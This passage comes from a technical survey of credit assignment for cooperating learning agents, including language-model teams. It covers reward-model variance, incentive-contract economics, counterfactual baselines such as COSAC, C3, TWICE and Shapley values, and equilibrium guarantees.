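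In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing high-quality reward model to play the part of the true reward, because human judgements would have been expensive. They then trained five less accurate reward models, which differed in how many of their training examples came from the language model's own answers. They also made a version of the true reward that kept its ranking but had smaller gaps between likely answers. All the rewards were on the same scale, since multiplying a reward by 10 would otherwise multiply its variance by 100. The table shows five of the seven rewards:

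| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on its own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training on an imperfect reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

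After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. For accuracy on the model's own answers, it was −0.28. The negative sign means little, because the comparison covered only a few reward models and included one that the experimenters made accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In another experiment, the publicly available reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

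For a team, a better baseline therefore can't fix a flat reward, because it leaves the reward gaps between an agent's options unchanged. G³ would widen some of the gaps, but it can mislead an agent that judges its options by average reward, as √G did. The size of the gaps matters less if the agent picks the best of several candidates. Razin and colleagues note that when a language model produces several answers and the reward model selects one, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

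### Noise and distortion in economics

Economists have studied similar trade-offs in employees' pay. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmstrom, 1979), a firm can see an employee's output, which depends partly on luck, but not how hard the employee works. Paying for output encourages effort, but it also makes the employee's income depend on luck. If the employee dislikes risk, the firm has to pay more on average to compensate.

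Holmstrom asked when a further signal would improve such a contract. The answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that the signal helps exactly when it says something about effort that output alone doesn't. If x is output, y is the signal and e is effort, the signal is worthless when the probability of seeing x and y together has the form

p(x, y | e) = h(x, y) × k(x, e).

In that case, anyone who knows x learns nothing more about e from y. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* cites a textbook that calls the principle one of the few general results in this field.

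A signal can be useful even if the employee has no influence on it. Total sales across an industry don't depend on how hard one salesperson works, but they help show whether that person's good year came from effort or from a strong market. The baseline in a difference reward similarly helps separate the agent's contribution from the effects of everything else.

The analogy does not extend to why noise is harmful. Holmstrom assumed a risk-averse employee because otherwise the firm can avoid the problem. Harris and Raviv (1979) had shown that the firm gains nothing from monitoring an employee who is indifferent to risk, because it can let the employee keep the whole output in return for a fixed fee. The employee's reward is then G minus a constant, so they bear the full consequences of their choices.

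For a learning agent, G minus a constant is the team reward with all its noise. The agent has no income at risk, so it doesn't need extra pay to accept the noise, but it does need more trials to learn what its actions do. A good baseline is therefore valuable to a learning agent even when it is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom's model leaves out this benefit because the employee in it already knows what his actions do. A firm also has to pay a risk-averse employee for bearing risk in every period, whereas a learning agent needs the extra trials mainly during training.

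Even in economics, more precision isn't always worth much. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb describe cases where less noise weakens the incentive to work, and where the gains from precision fall towards zero. For example, an employee who gets a bonus only above a very high target may need both effort and luck to reach it, so they may not try if luck plays a smaller part.

George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) adds the possibility that the firm measures the wrong thing. An employee divides effort among several tasks. One unit of effort on task k adds f_k to the firm's value and g_k to measured performance, of which the employee gets a share b. In a simple version of the model, effort a_k on task k costs the employee a_k²/2.

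1. The employee puts effort b·g_k into each task, because that is where the extra pay stops covering the extra cost.
2. This creates a value of b·Σ f_k g_k. The effort costs b²·Σ g_k²/2, and the risk costs b²rσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the measurement noise and r is how strongly the employee dislikes risk.
3. The best share is b = Σ f_k g_k / (Σ g_k² + rσ²), and the net gain is then (Σ f_k g_k)² / [2(Σ g_k² + rσ²)].

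Suppose there are two tasks, and each unit of effort on either adds 1 to the firm's value. The firm can base pay on total value, which is well aligned but noisy, or on the first task alone, which it can measure perfectly. Paying on total value gives a net gain of 2/(2 + rσ²), and paying on the first task alone gives 1/2. The aligned measure is better only if rσ² is below 2. Above that, the firm gains more by paying for the first task alone, even though the employee will neglect the second.

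If the employee doesn't mind risk, r is zero and the aligned measure is always better, with a gain of 1 instead of 1/2. An aligned reward would also be better for a trained agent with unlimited practice, as long as the reward isn't flat. With a limited number of trials, noise is a problem again, and a distorted but clearer reward can do better, as the partial difference reward did in the fixed rover world.

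Evidence for the economic version of this trade-off is also uneven. If risk makes performance pay expensive, we would expect less of it in more uncertain lines of work, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that empirical studies have had little success in finding this pattern.

### What a difference reward no longer tells the agent

A difference reward subtracts the other agents' contribution, which also removes information about how the team is doing. In the original three-site example, agent 3 gets a reward of 6 whenever it is alone at site B, but G is 10 if the other two agents are both at C, 16 if they are both at A, and 20, the highest possible value, if one is at each.

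This is harmless while agent 3 is only choosing among its own options, but the team's score may be useful to it for other reasons. For example, a learner might explore more or ask for help when results are poor. The team reward would indicate, at least roughly, when to do so.

The principal can't recover the team's score by adding up the difference rewards either. When all three agents are at A, their rewards add up to 0, although G is 10. In the version where X needs all three agents, each agent at X gets 12 because the visit would fail without that agent. Their rewards add up to 36, but G is 12, and a different arrangement would have given 20. An operator who watched only the rewards would think the team at X was doing very well. The principal therefore has to track G separately. An agent that needs to know the team's score can receive G as an observation and still learn from its difference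 reward.

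## Computing the counterfactual in teams of language-model agents

The baseline of a difference reward is much harder to compute for a team of language models than for the three sites. Each action is a whole message, so nobody can list the alternatives and average over them, as the aristocrat utility requires. The agents also tend to act in turn, so one agent's message changes what the later agents write.

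Suppose a planner writes a plan, and a coder reads it and writes a program. G is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The planner writes plan X half the time and plan Y the other half. The program passes 80 percent of the time after plan X and 40 percent after plan Y.

How much plan X is worth depends on what "everyone else stays fixed" means:

- **Later messages frozen.** We swap the plans but keep the program that the coder actually wrote. The tests run only on the program, so G stays the same and the plan is worth nothing.
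- **Later agents rerun.** We keep the coder's policy fixed, meaning the way it responds to what it reads, and let it write a new program for each plan. Plan X then raises the chance of passing by 40 percentage points.

Freezing is harmless when agents act at the same time, but useless for the planner. With the coder's program frozen, both plans give the same G, so a reward that favours plan X isn't factored in the frozen sense. The principal needs the version that reruns the coder after the plan changes. Because the coder's response is partly random, the sign condition then has to compare average values of G.

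### COSAC: a baseline built from earlier messages

*COSAC* carries factoredness, opacity and the aristocrat utility over to agents that act in sequence. When an agent's turn comes, it has seen the messages before its own, called the prefix. Its credit for writing message a is

(expected G after the prefix and a) − (expected G after the prefix).

Both terms average over what the later agents might write. The second term, the baseline, also averages over the messages the agent itself might have written.

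The planner's baseline is 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4. The coder's baseline is 0.8 if it received plan X and 0.4 if it received plan Y.

| Plan | Planner's credit | Coder's credit if the program passes | Coder's credit if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Y | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

A coder that fails after plan Y loses less credit than one that fails after plan X, because Y is the worse plan and accounts for part of the failure. The two agents' credits add up to G minus the team's expected score of 0.6. This works in longer chains too, since each agent's baseline is the first term in the previous agent's credit, so the intermediate terms cancel when the credits are summed. Ordinary difference rewards don't add up in this way.

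The baseline can't use later messages, because the agent influences them. If the planner's baseline used the coder's actual program, it would equal G and the planner's credit would always be zero. The gate example went wrong for the same reason.

Among baselines that depend only on the prefix, the expected score minimises the average squared credit, because the mean of a set of numbers minimises the average squared distance to them. *COSAC* defines opacity as the variance in an agent's reward when its own action is fixed and the others' actions vary. The theorem doesn't minimise opacity directly, because it first averages over what the later agents write. The baseline removes differences caused by a good or bad prefix, but it can't remove the effect of random variation in what the later agents write in a single run.

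In practice, the method estimates these averages without scoring any additional runs:

1. The team completes a batch of runs, and the evaluator scores each final result once.
2. A regression fits the scores as a sum of separate numbers, one for each agent's action.
3. Starting from a recorded prefix, the later agents write several continuations of the agent's actual message. They also write continuations of fresh messages from the same agent. The fitted model scores all of these.
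4. The agent's credit is the difference between the two average scores. The earlier agents' terms are the same in both and cancel.
5. The agents update their policies in the order in which they act. When an agent's turn comes, the agents after it still have the policies that produced the batch, so their continuations are up to date.

The credit has a direct part, from the agent's own term, and an indirect part, from its influence on later agents. Updating in this order avoids reweighting old runs, a correction whose noise can grow exponentially with the number of agents already updated. But the prefixes still come from the earlier agents' old policies, so an agent may learn to respond to messages its teammates no longer write.

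### When the fitted model is wrong

If the fitted model is exact, the credit ranks an agent's messages in the same order as expected G, so it is factored in the rerun sense. If the model is inexact, the error depends on how much the model's mistakes vary with the agent's action and how strongly that action changes later behaviour.

A sum of separate terms can completely fail to capture what a task rewards. *COSAC* tested this with a game in which two agents each choose one of four actions, and the second agent sees the first one's choice. They get 1 if their choices are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. No agent acts after the second one, so its credit under the additive model has only a direct part. That part ranks the second agent's actions in the same order whatever the first agent chose, but the right action depends on the first agent's choice, as it did with G = z_i × z_-i.

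Adding a term for every pair of actions cut the error in the second agent's credit from 1.74 to 0.64. The loss during learning, relative to the best possible play, fell from 0.144 to 0.084. The loss was 0.104 with the plain team reward, so the additive model had done worse than giving no individual credit. Pair terms solve the problem in this game, but their number grows quickly with more agents and actions.

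In a larger simulation with known rewards, the benefit again depended on team size. With two agents, the team reward lost 0.116 and COSAC lost 0.125, but with ten agents, the team reward lost 0.125 and COSAC lost 0.102. The indirect part of the credit helped only when agents responded strongly to earlier choices.

The results with language models are less clear. Four small models took turns answering ten science questions, each reading the previous answers. When the models were rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer, the average reward over training was 0.72 with COSAC and 0.66 with the team reward. When they were rewarded for individual correctness, the final reward was slightly higher with the team reward (0.92) than with COSAC (0.90), but the difference is within the margin of error.

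On ten programming tasks, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked together on one program, which was scored on its unit tests. To fit the reward model, COSAC grouped their similar messages and treated each group as one action. COSAC's average reward over training was 0.95, compared with 0.87 for training on the team reward, but a single task accounted for 81 percent of the gain. The two methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the benefit was mainly faster learning on a few tasks.

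### Running the alternative

A designer can run an alternative to get its score instead of predicting it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (CCPO) removes an agent and has the rest of the team answer without it. *The Trace Is the State* uses a method called C3, which replaces one message in a recorded run and reruns everything after it. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) also replace one choice, but their method, TWICE, reuses the random draws from the original run.

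| Method | What stays fixed | What runs again | Extra cost | Factored, in the rerun sense, if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (CCPO) | The question and the other agent's policy | The other agent, without the deleted agent's message | One more answer to write and score per run | The new run doesn't depend on the deleted message |
| Replay (C3) | All earlier messages and the later agents' policies | Every later agent, for each alternative message | Continuations and scores for each alternative | The record contains everything that affects what follows |
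| Shared draws (TWICE) | Earlier turns and later random draws | Everything from the changed turn onwards | One new turn and continuation for each turn tested | The new run is a fair sample and its score doesn't depend on the original choice |

The condition for deletion would fail, for example, if we deleted the planner from a chain of three agents but kept the program that the coder wrote from the planner's plan. The baseline would then still depend on what the planner did.

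### Deletion and unfamiliar conversations

CCPO trains a Thinker, which writes reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit starts from the team's score minus the score the Solver gets when it sees only the question. The Solver's solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote in that run, so its score is a valid baseline.

The Solver can't have a matching reward, because removing the Solver would leave no answer. Instead, it gets a weighted mix of the team's score and its own solo score, with more weight on the team's score if the Thinker has helped in the past. This mix isn't factored, because it can rise while the team's score falls if the Solver gets better at working alone but makes worse use of the Thinker's reasoning.

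Deletion also puts the remaining agents in situations they haven't trained for. Suppose our coder has always had a plan and passes only 10 percent of the time without one. With deletion, plan X gets a credit of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and plan Y gets 0.3. With COSAC's baseline, they got 0.2 and −0.2. Plan X is still ahead by 0.4, but both credits are 0.5 higher, so even the worse plan gets positive credit.

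The extra 0.5 is harmless if training compares only different plans for the same question, but it matters if someone compares the planner's credit with the coder's or asks whether the team needs a planner at all. A coder trained to work alone might pass 60 percent of the time. The difference reward for radiology reports had a similar problem when its global agent had to work from incomplete input.

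*The Trace Is the State* measures this shift by the total variation distance between the inputs a later agent sees with and without the deleted agent. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When the later agent reads the deleted agent's message word for word, the distance is at least 1 minus the probability that the message would have been empty. The distance is therefore 1 for a planner that always writes something, so deleting the planner leaves the coder with only inputs it would never have seen in the full team.

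The resulting shift in credit is at most this distance times the gap between the highest and lowest expected scores, and it may be much smaller. Drawing more samples gives a more precise measurement of the shift but doesn't reduce it.

The paper measured the shift by blanking out the first agent's message on 150 mathematics questions. On 52 of them, the message strongly influenced the final answer and different messages led to different scores. Deleting the message changed the average score on 49 of those 52. The changes averaged only 0.02, but half of them fell outside the range from −0.08 to 0.19, so a designer can't correct for the shift by subtracting the same constant on every question.

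For all four base models in CCPO's main comparison, deletion credit improved accuracy on a standard mathematics test by 1 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward. Other results were mixed, and one model's accuracy on competition problems fell from 57.5 to 45 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra scoring calls, so the comparison doesn't show whether deletion is the best use of a fixed budget.

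### Replay from the record

C3 avoids the unfamiliar conversations that deleting a message creates. It returns to the point just before a message, has the same agent write several alternatives, and lets the later agents finish the run after each one. An alternative's credit is its average final score minus the average for the other alternatives. The baseline leaves out the alternative's own score so that a good message doesn't raise the baseline it is compared with.

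Replay gives unbiased credit only if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results, memory and decisions about which agent acts next. If part of the run is random, the replay can resample it, which adds noise but no bias. If an agent has changed an outside database that the replay doesn't restore, a later agent may respond to the wrong state, and the credit may no longer be factored.

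The paper compared replay with a learned critic, which predicts the value of each alternative much as COMA's critic does. Both ranked four alternative messages, and the reference ranking came from 16 fresh continuations of each message. Replay with four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, and the critic had 0.29. A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of only 0.73 with the reference, so replay was already close to the best this test could measure.

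A two-agent team trained with replay scored 82.8 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 74.5 percent when trained with a shared score and 69.3 percent with a critic. These teams had a limit of 512 tokens (word pieces) per message. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5 percent, and replay raised this to only 89.5 percent. Much of the larger gain at 512 tokens may therefore have come from learning to finish within the limit.

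For two agents, replay can require fewer messages than separate runs. C3 sampled two messages from the first agent and four answers to each, for a total of ten messages and eight scores. Eight separate runs would need 16 messages for the same number of scores. In longer chains, replay needs separate alternatives and continuations for each agent. When *COSAC* gave every method the same number of scored runs in its simulation, replay did worst with ten agents, losing 0.273 against COSAC's 0.102, because it used many of its runs on counterfactuals and could make fewer updates.

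Replay also can't distinguish between an agent's alternatives when their results hardly differ. In a real ten-agent chain, the first agent only restated the problem, and its alternatives led to nearly the same results. Rankings of those alternatives from two halves of the replay data had an agreement of just 0.01.

### Sharing the luck

COSAC's baseline leaves out later messages because the agent can influence them. But the agent can't influence the random draws used to generate those messages, so a baseline may depend on the draws, which are part of z_-i. Reusing the draws removes luck that would have helped or hurt all of the agent's options alike.

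Suppose one plan passes 55 percent of the time and another 45 percent. If we run the plans in pairs, with independent luck for each run, the worse plan passes while the better one fails in about 20 percent of pairs. By the two-standard-error rule, we need 198 pairs to tell the plans apart. If we could share the luck so well that the better plan passed whenever the worse one did, the results would differ in only 10 percent of pairs, always in favor of the better plan, and 36 pairs would be enough. With a gap of one percentage point, we would need about 20,000 pairs with independent luck and 400 with luck shared this well.

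A language model can choose its next token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. TWICE labels these random numbers by turn, line and position. After the changed turn, the alternative run reuses the numbers with the same labels, so later turns get their original numbers even if the new turn is longer than the original.

The two runs may still diverge, because the model reads different text in each and may choose different words. This makes the credit noisier but not biased, since each run on its own is a fair sample of the agent's behaviour. To save computation, TWICE can also skip some comparisons and give more weight to the ones it runs, which keeps the credit correct on average.

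Surio and colleagues tested TWICE by assigning credit to each turn of single agents that answered questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Shared draws cut the variance of a comparison by 57 percent on average. They helped most with decisions that made little difference, which are the hardest to judge. Among decisions with a noticeable effect, TWICE gave credit with the wrong sign 6.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for a similar method with independent draws.

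A three-billion-parameter model averaged 42.7 percent accuracy on seven question sets with TWICE and 37.4 percent with ordinary training on the final score. The same method with independent rather than shared random draws reached 41.2 percent, so sharing the draws accounted for about 1.5 of the 5.3 points. TWICE generated 1.7 times as many tokens as ordinary training, but doubling the number of ordinary runs raised accuracy to only 38.1 percent.

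The same argument should apply to a team. Given an alternative plan, the coder would respond using its original random draws. This would save many runs only if the tools gave repeatable results, and these experiments don't show how well the draws would stay matched across different agents.

### Averaging over smaller teams

The methods so far measure what an agent contributes when the rest of the team is in place. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, also count what it would contribute to smaller teams. If the agents join one at a time in random order, an agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which G rises when it joins. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduced SHARP, which uses Shapley values to assign credit in language-model teams.

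Shapley values always add up to G (if an empty team scores zero), but as rewards they are generally not factored. In the original three-site example, the Shapley value splits each site's value equally among its visitors. With agent 1 at A and agent 2 at B, agent 3's options are:

| Agent 3 visits | G | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 4 |

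Agent 3's visit to A adds 10 if agent 3 joins before agent 1, and nothing if it joins afterwards. The average is 5, so agent 3 prefers A to C, although this lowers G from 20 to 16. Averaging over coalitions gives agent 3 credit for being useful in teams that don't exist. This does no harm if agent 3's contribution is the same whichever teammates are present, but then the ordinary difference reward gives the same value with less computation.

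With language models, the problem with deleting agents also gets worse in smaller coalitions, because the more agents are missing, the less the conversation resembles anything the remaining agents have encountered.

Shapley values can still help decide which agents a team needs. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared them with deleting one agent at a time. The two methods usually ranked agents fairly similarly, and single deletions used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. But in a test on office tasks, two agents had the same role, so the team lost little when either was missing. Single deletions gave most agents almost no credit, while Shapley values captured what they contributed in smaller teams.

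### Deleting an agent or replacing its model

Lu and colleagues also compared deletion with replacement, in which an agent keeps its role, instructions and tools but runs on a different language model. Deletion measures how much the team depends on having an agent in that role, while replacement measures how much the choice of model matters.

The difference was clear in teams with an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks and combines the results. On a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, deletion concentrated the credit on agents the team couldn't run without. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal credit for all agents, deletion scored 0.58 and replacement 0.93. In teams where all agents communicated as equals, deletion spread credit more evenly than replacement, scoring 0.71 to replacement's 0.47.

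Asking a language model what would happen without an agent takes less compute than running the smaller team, but the predictions were unreliable. On the same benchmark, 30 to 52 percent of them were wrong, and most of the errors were predictions that the team would succeed when it failed.

The best test depends on what the principal plans to change. Lu and colleagues compared ways of assigning credit to choose one agent whose instructions they would improve. Choosing by deletion-based Shapley values led to an average success rate of 44.2 percent, while choosing by testing improved instructions on one agent at a time led to 48 percent. Deletion-based values can be high for an agent that is essential to the team but has little room for improvement.

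Credit also depends on which G the principal chooses. Lu and colleagues replaced the models behind individual agents in a medical team and scored the team on diagnostic accuracy and ethical reasoning. The ranking of the agents nearly reversed between the two scores. Replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement for any agent. The safety reviewer was an exception, because replacing its model lowered both scores.

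Replacing the models of the specialist and two other agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Deleting three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. If G had measured only accuracy, even an exact calculation of each agent's credit would have favoured keeping the specialist's original model.

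## When several agents improve at once

Factoredness covers changes by one agent at a time, but agents that learn together usually change at the same time. In the original three-site example, G is 10 when all three agents are at A. If any one of them moves alone to B, G rises to 16 and that agent's difference reward rises from 0 to 6. If all three move to B in the same round, no agent is left at A and G falls to 6.

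When all three agents are at B, each agent's best move is to return to A, which gives it a difference reward of 10. If all three return, G is 10 again. Agents that always choose the best reply to the previous round will therefore alternate between A and B forever, and G will average 8, which is less than if they had never moved.

### Taking turns

The simplest remedy is to let only one agent change at a time. If agent 1 goes to B, G rises to 16. Agent 2 would then get nothing at A or B but 4 at C, so it goes to C, and G reaches its maximum of 20. In any finite factored system, improving one agent at a time keeps raising G until the team reaches a Nash equilibrium.

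Reaching an equilibrium can take a long time. If the site values are whole numbers, every improvement adds at least 1 to G, so the three-site example allows at most 20 improvements, but this limit grows with the values. *Covering Games* (Gairing, 2010) shows that when the values can be any size, finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a broad class of local-search problems. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (Konda, Chandan and colleagues, 2024) notes that reaching an equilibrium may take exponential time.

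The equilibrium can also be worse than the best plan. Suppose there are only two agents, and agent 1 can reach only A or B while agent 2 can reach only A or C. With agent 1 at A and agent 2 at C, G is 14. G drops to 10 if only agent 1 moves to B or only agent 2 moves to A, but it rises to 16 if both move. Neither agent has a reason to move alone, so both stay.

The loss is small here, but it can be larger with other values. If A is worth 10, B is worth 9.9 and C is worth 0.1, the agents can get stuck at 10.1 even though the best plan gives 19.9.

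### How poor an equilibrium can be

With difference rewards, every equilibrium reaches at least half the best possible G if G is monotone and submodular, as many objectives are. Monotone means that an extra visit never lowers G. Submodular means that returns diminish, so a visit adds no more to a large set of visits than it would to a smaller set within it. The bound follows from a result that Adrian Vetta proved in 2002. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016) extends that result to groups of agents.

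To prove the result for difference rewards, let a be an equilibrium and o the best plan, and assume G is zero when nobody visits anything.

1. At the equilibrium, each agent's difference reward is at least what the agent would get by switching to its part in o.
2. Because of diminishing returns, that is at least what its part in o would add on top of all the visits in a and the parts of the agents before it in o. Added up over the agents, these amounts give the value of a and o combined, minus G(a). This is at least G(o) − G(a), because G is monotone.
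3. Diminishing returns also mean that the difference rewards at a add up to no more than G(a).
4. So G(a) is at least G(o) − G(a), which makes it at least half of G(o).

The team reward has the same equilibria and therefore the same guarantee. Site X, which needed two visitors, breaks the condition because the second visit adds more than the first. If X were worth 1,000, three agents at A, B and C would still have no reason to move, and G would be 20 even though the best plan gives 1,010.

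The guarantee improves if repeat visits are useful. Suppose each visit succeeds with probability p, and a site counts if at least one visit succeeds. The guarantee for difference rewards is then 1/(1 + p), by an exact formula in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018). This is 1/2 when p = 1 and 2/3 when p = 1/2.

### Less aligned rewards with better worst cases

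*Distributed Welfare Games* (Marden and Wierman, 2013) studies how to choose agents' rewards when a team has to divide itself among resources. Later work often judges such rewards by the price of anarchy, which is G at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible G. By that measure, some rewards that aren't factored do better than difference rewards.

Gairing considered covering problems, in which each item counts once however many agents cover it, as in the three-site example. Each visitor to a site gets a fraction f(j) of the site's value, where j is the number of visitors. The difference reward is the case where a lone visitor gets everything and nobody gets anything once there are two. Gairing's rule instead uses

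f(j) = (j − 1)! × [e − (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/(j − 1)!)] / (e − 1),

which gives 1, 0.418 and 0.254 for one, two and three visitors. Every equilibrium then reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible G, or about 63 percent. Gairing proved that no other choice of f can guarantee more in teams of every size.

Under the rule, the two agents no longer stay at A and C. Agent 2 gets 4 at C but would get 4.18 by joining agent 1 at A, so it moves, and G falls from 14 to 10. Agent 1 now gets only 4.18 at A and can get 6 at B, so it moves to B, and G rises to 16.

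The same incentive does harm if agent 1 can reach only A. Agent 2 still prefers 4.18 at A to 4 at C, but agent 1 cannot move elsewhere, so G stays at 10. The best plan, with G at 14, is no longer an equilibrium.

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for rules of this kind, as long as the share doesn't rise with the number of visitors. If a rule guarantees more than half of the best G at the worst equilibrium, there are problems where even its best equilibrium falls short of the optimum. Their formulas give these guarantees for teams of any size:

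| Rule | Share for each of 1, 2, 3 visitors | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Intermediate rule | 1, 0.333, 0 | 60% | 75% |
| Gairing's rule | 1, 0.418, 0.254 | 63% | 63% |
| Equal shares | 1, 0.5, 0.333 | 50% | 50% |

In this example, the Shapley values are equal shares. Equal shares do no better than difference rewards at the worst equilibrium and much worse at the best, so not every kind of misalignment helps.

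Agents with more information can avoid the trade-off. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent switch between two rules. The agent compares the best site it can reach that no other agent covers with the uncovered sites that teammates could move to if it took over their current sites. If one of those is worth more, it uses Gairing's rule, and otherwise it uses the difference reward. Agent 2 would then give up C when agent 1 can move to B, but stay at C when agent 1 can reach only A. This combination guarantees 63 percent at the worst equilibrium and 100 percent at the best, but the agents need the extra information to use it.

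For problems other than covering, the first part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) shows how to find the rule with the best worst case by solving a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. The designer needs to know how the value of a resource depends on the number of agents using it, but not which resources each agent can reach.

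These guarantees apply only once the agents have reached an equilibrium. Konda and colleagues studied what turn-taking can guarantee after a fixed number of rounds, if the agents start with nothing and each gets one turn per round. The guarantee depends on the curvature C, which is 0 if extra visitors are worth as much as the first and 1 if they eventually add nothing.

| Reward | Guarantee after any fixed number of rounds | Guarantee in the limit |
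|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1/(1 + C) | 1/(1 + C) |
| Best design for that horizon | 1 − C/2 | 1 − C/e |

In covering problems C is 1, so the team reward's guarantee of one half is already the best possible for any fixed number of rounds. A rule like Gairing's has a better guarantee only in the limit, as the number of rounds grows. Konda and colleagues also proved that choosing a reward for its long-run guarantee can make its short-run guarantee arbitrarily bad. A designer therefore has less reason to give up factoredness when the agents have little time or the task keeps changing.

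### Partial updates and small steps

Agents can also change in the same round if each moves only some of the time. Suppose all three are at A, and each moves to B with probability one half. In 75 percent of cases, one or two move and G rises to 16. All three move in 12.5 percent of cases, so the pile-up at B is much less likely than before. If each agent moves with probability 0.1, the pile-up happens in only one round in a thousand, but in 73 percent of rounds nobody moves.

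Policy-gradient learners can take small steps instead. If each agent goes to B with probability ε and otherwise stays at A, the expected value of G is

10 + 18ε − 18ε² − 4ε³.

One agent making this change alone would add 6ε, so the term 18ε is the sum of the three separate improvements. The other terms come from the agents' changes interfering with each other, and they are tiny when ε is small. With ε at 0.01, the three changes together add 0.178 to expected G, compared with 0.18 without interference. With ε at 1, all three agents are at B and G is 6, as before. Small steps make simultaneous learning much safer, but the team needs more of them.

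Neither method helps the two agents stuck at A and C, because each agent would lose reward by moving even slightly towards its other site.

### Letting groups decide together

If those two agents chose jointly, they could raise G from 14 to 16 by swapping to B and A. The NASA group's subworlds, whose members share a reward, allow such changes, but the members still have to find them. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) studies teams in which any group of up to k agents can choose its actions jointly to raise G. It shows that such a team reaches, in finitely many steps, a state in which no group of up to k agents can raise G further.

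Larger groups give better guarantees, but slowly. Ferguson and colleagues derive guarantees by averaging over all groups of a given size. For a covering problem with n agents, this kind of averaging gives at least

(n − 1) / (2n − k − 1)

of the best possible G. In a team of 20, the guarantee is 50 percent when agents decide alone, 51 percent with pairs and 66 percent with groups of ten.

The work grows rapidly with group size. If each agent has three options, a pair has 9 joint choices and a group of ten has 59,049. A team of 20 contains 190 different pairs and 184,756 different groups of ten. Grouping is therefore most useful when the designer already knows which few agents need to change their choices together.

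### Colouring the interaction graph

Agents that can't affect each other don't need to take turns. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, October 2026) presents a theory that uses this fact to decide which changes a team can make at the same time. The theory is for language-model agents that each control one part of a shared solution, such as the routes of a few robots. The team tries to minimise a loss, so a lower loss corresponds to a higher G.

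Each agent searches for a better version of its own part while the other parts stay fixed. Its score combines a local objective with a correction for its effect on the rest of the solution. If the correction is exact, the score equals the change in the total loss, which makes it a difference reward with the agent's current choice as the baseline. A coordinator then decides which proposals to accept:

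1. Write the loss as a sum of terms and note which agents each term depends on.
2. Draw a graph that joins two agents whenever some term depends on both.
3. Give each agent a colour so that no two joined agents have the same one.
4. Check each proposal on its own and record how much it lowers the loss.
5. Accept the improvements from the colour with the largest total gain.

Agents of the same colour never appear in the same term, so each term is affected by at most one of the accepted changes. The separate gains therefore add up exactly, and the loss can't rise. For example, suppose agent 1 can visit A or B, agent 2 B or C, and agent 3 C or a new site Y. Agents 1 and 3 have no site in common, so they can have the same colour and move in the same round, while agent 2 needs a different colour. In the original example every agent can visit every site, so each needs its own colour and the method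 allows only one change per round.

Ilin and Richtárik's main theorem bounds the expected gap between the team's loss and the lowest possible loss. After K rounds, it is at most

(1 − α)^K × (initial gap) + (B/α) × [1 − (1 − α)^K], with α = μq/κ.

Here κ is the number of colours, and each agent's search finds, on average, at least a share q of the available improvement. The agents' best separate improvements must add up to at least μ times the remaining gap. B measures the errors in the corrections and is zero if the corrections are exact.

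The bound follows from what happens in one round. The available improvements add up to at least μ times the gap. The agents find at least a share q of that total, and choosing the best colour keeps at least 1/κ of what they find. Each round therefore closes at least a share α = qμ/κ of the gap, less the loss B from wrong corrections. On one of the paper's maps, μ was 0.43, q was about 0.66 and κ was 3, so α is about 0.095. With exact corrections, the gap would shrink by at least 9.5 percent per round on average.

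No positive μ satisfies the condition in the trap at A and C, because the gap there is 2 but neither agent can improve anything alone. The theorem guarantees convergence to the optimum only for tasks where every state that no single agent can improve is already optimal. Colouring prevents harmful joint changes, but it does not help agents make the joint changes needed to escape a trap.

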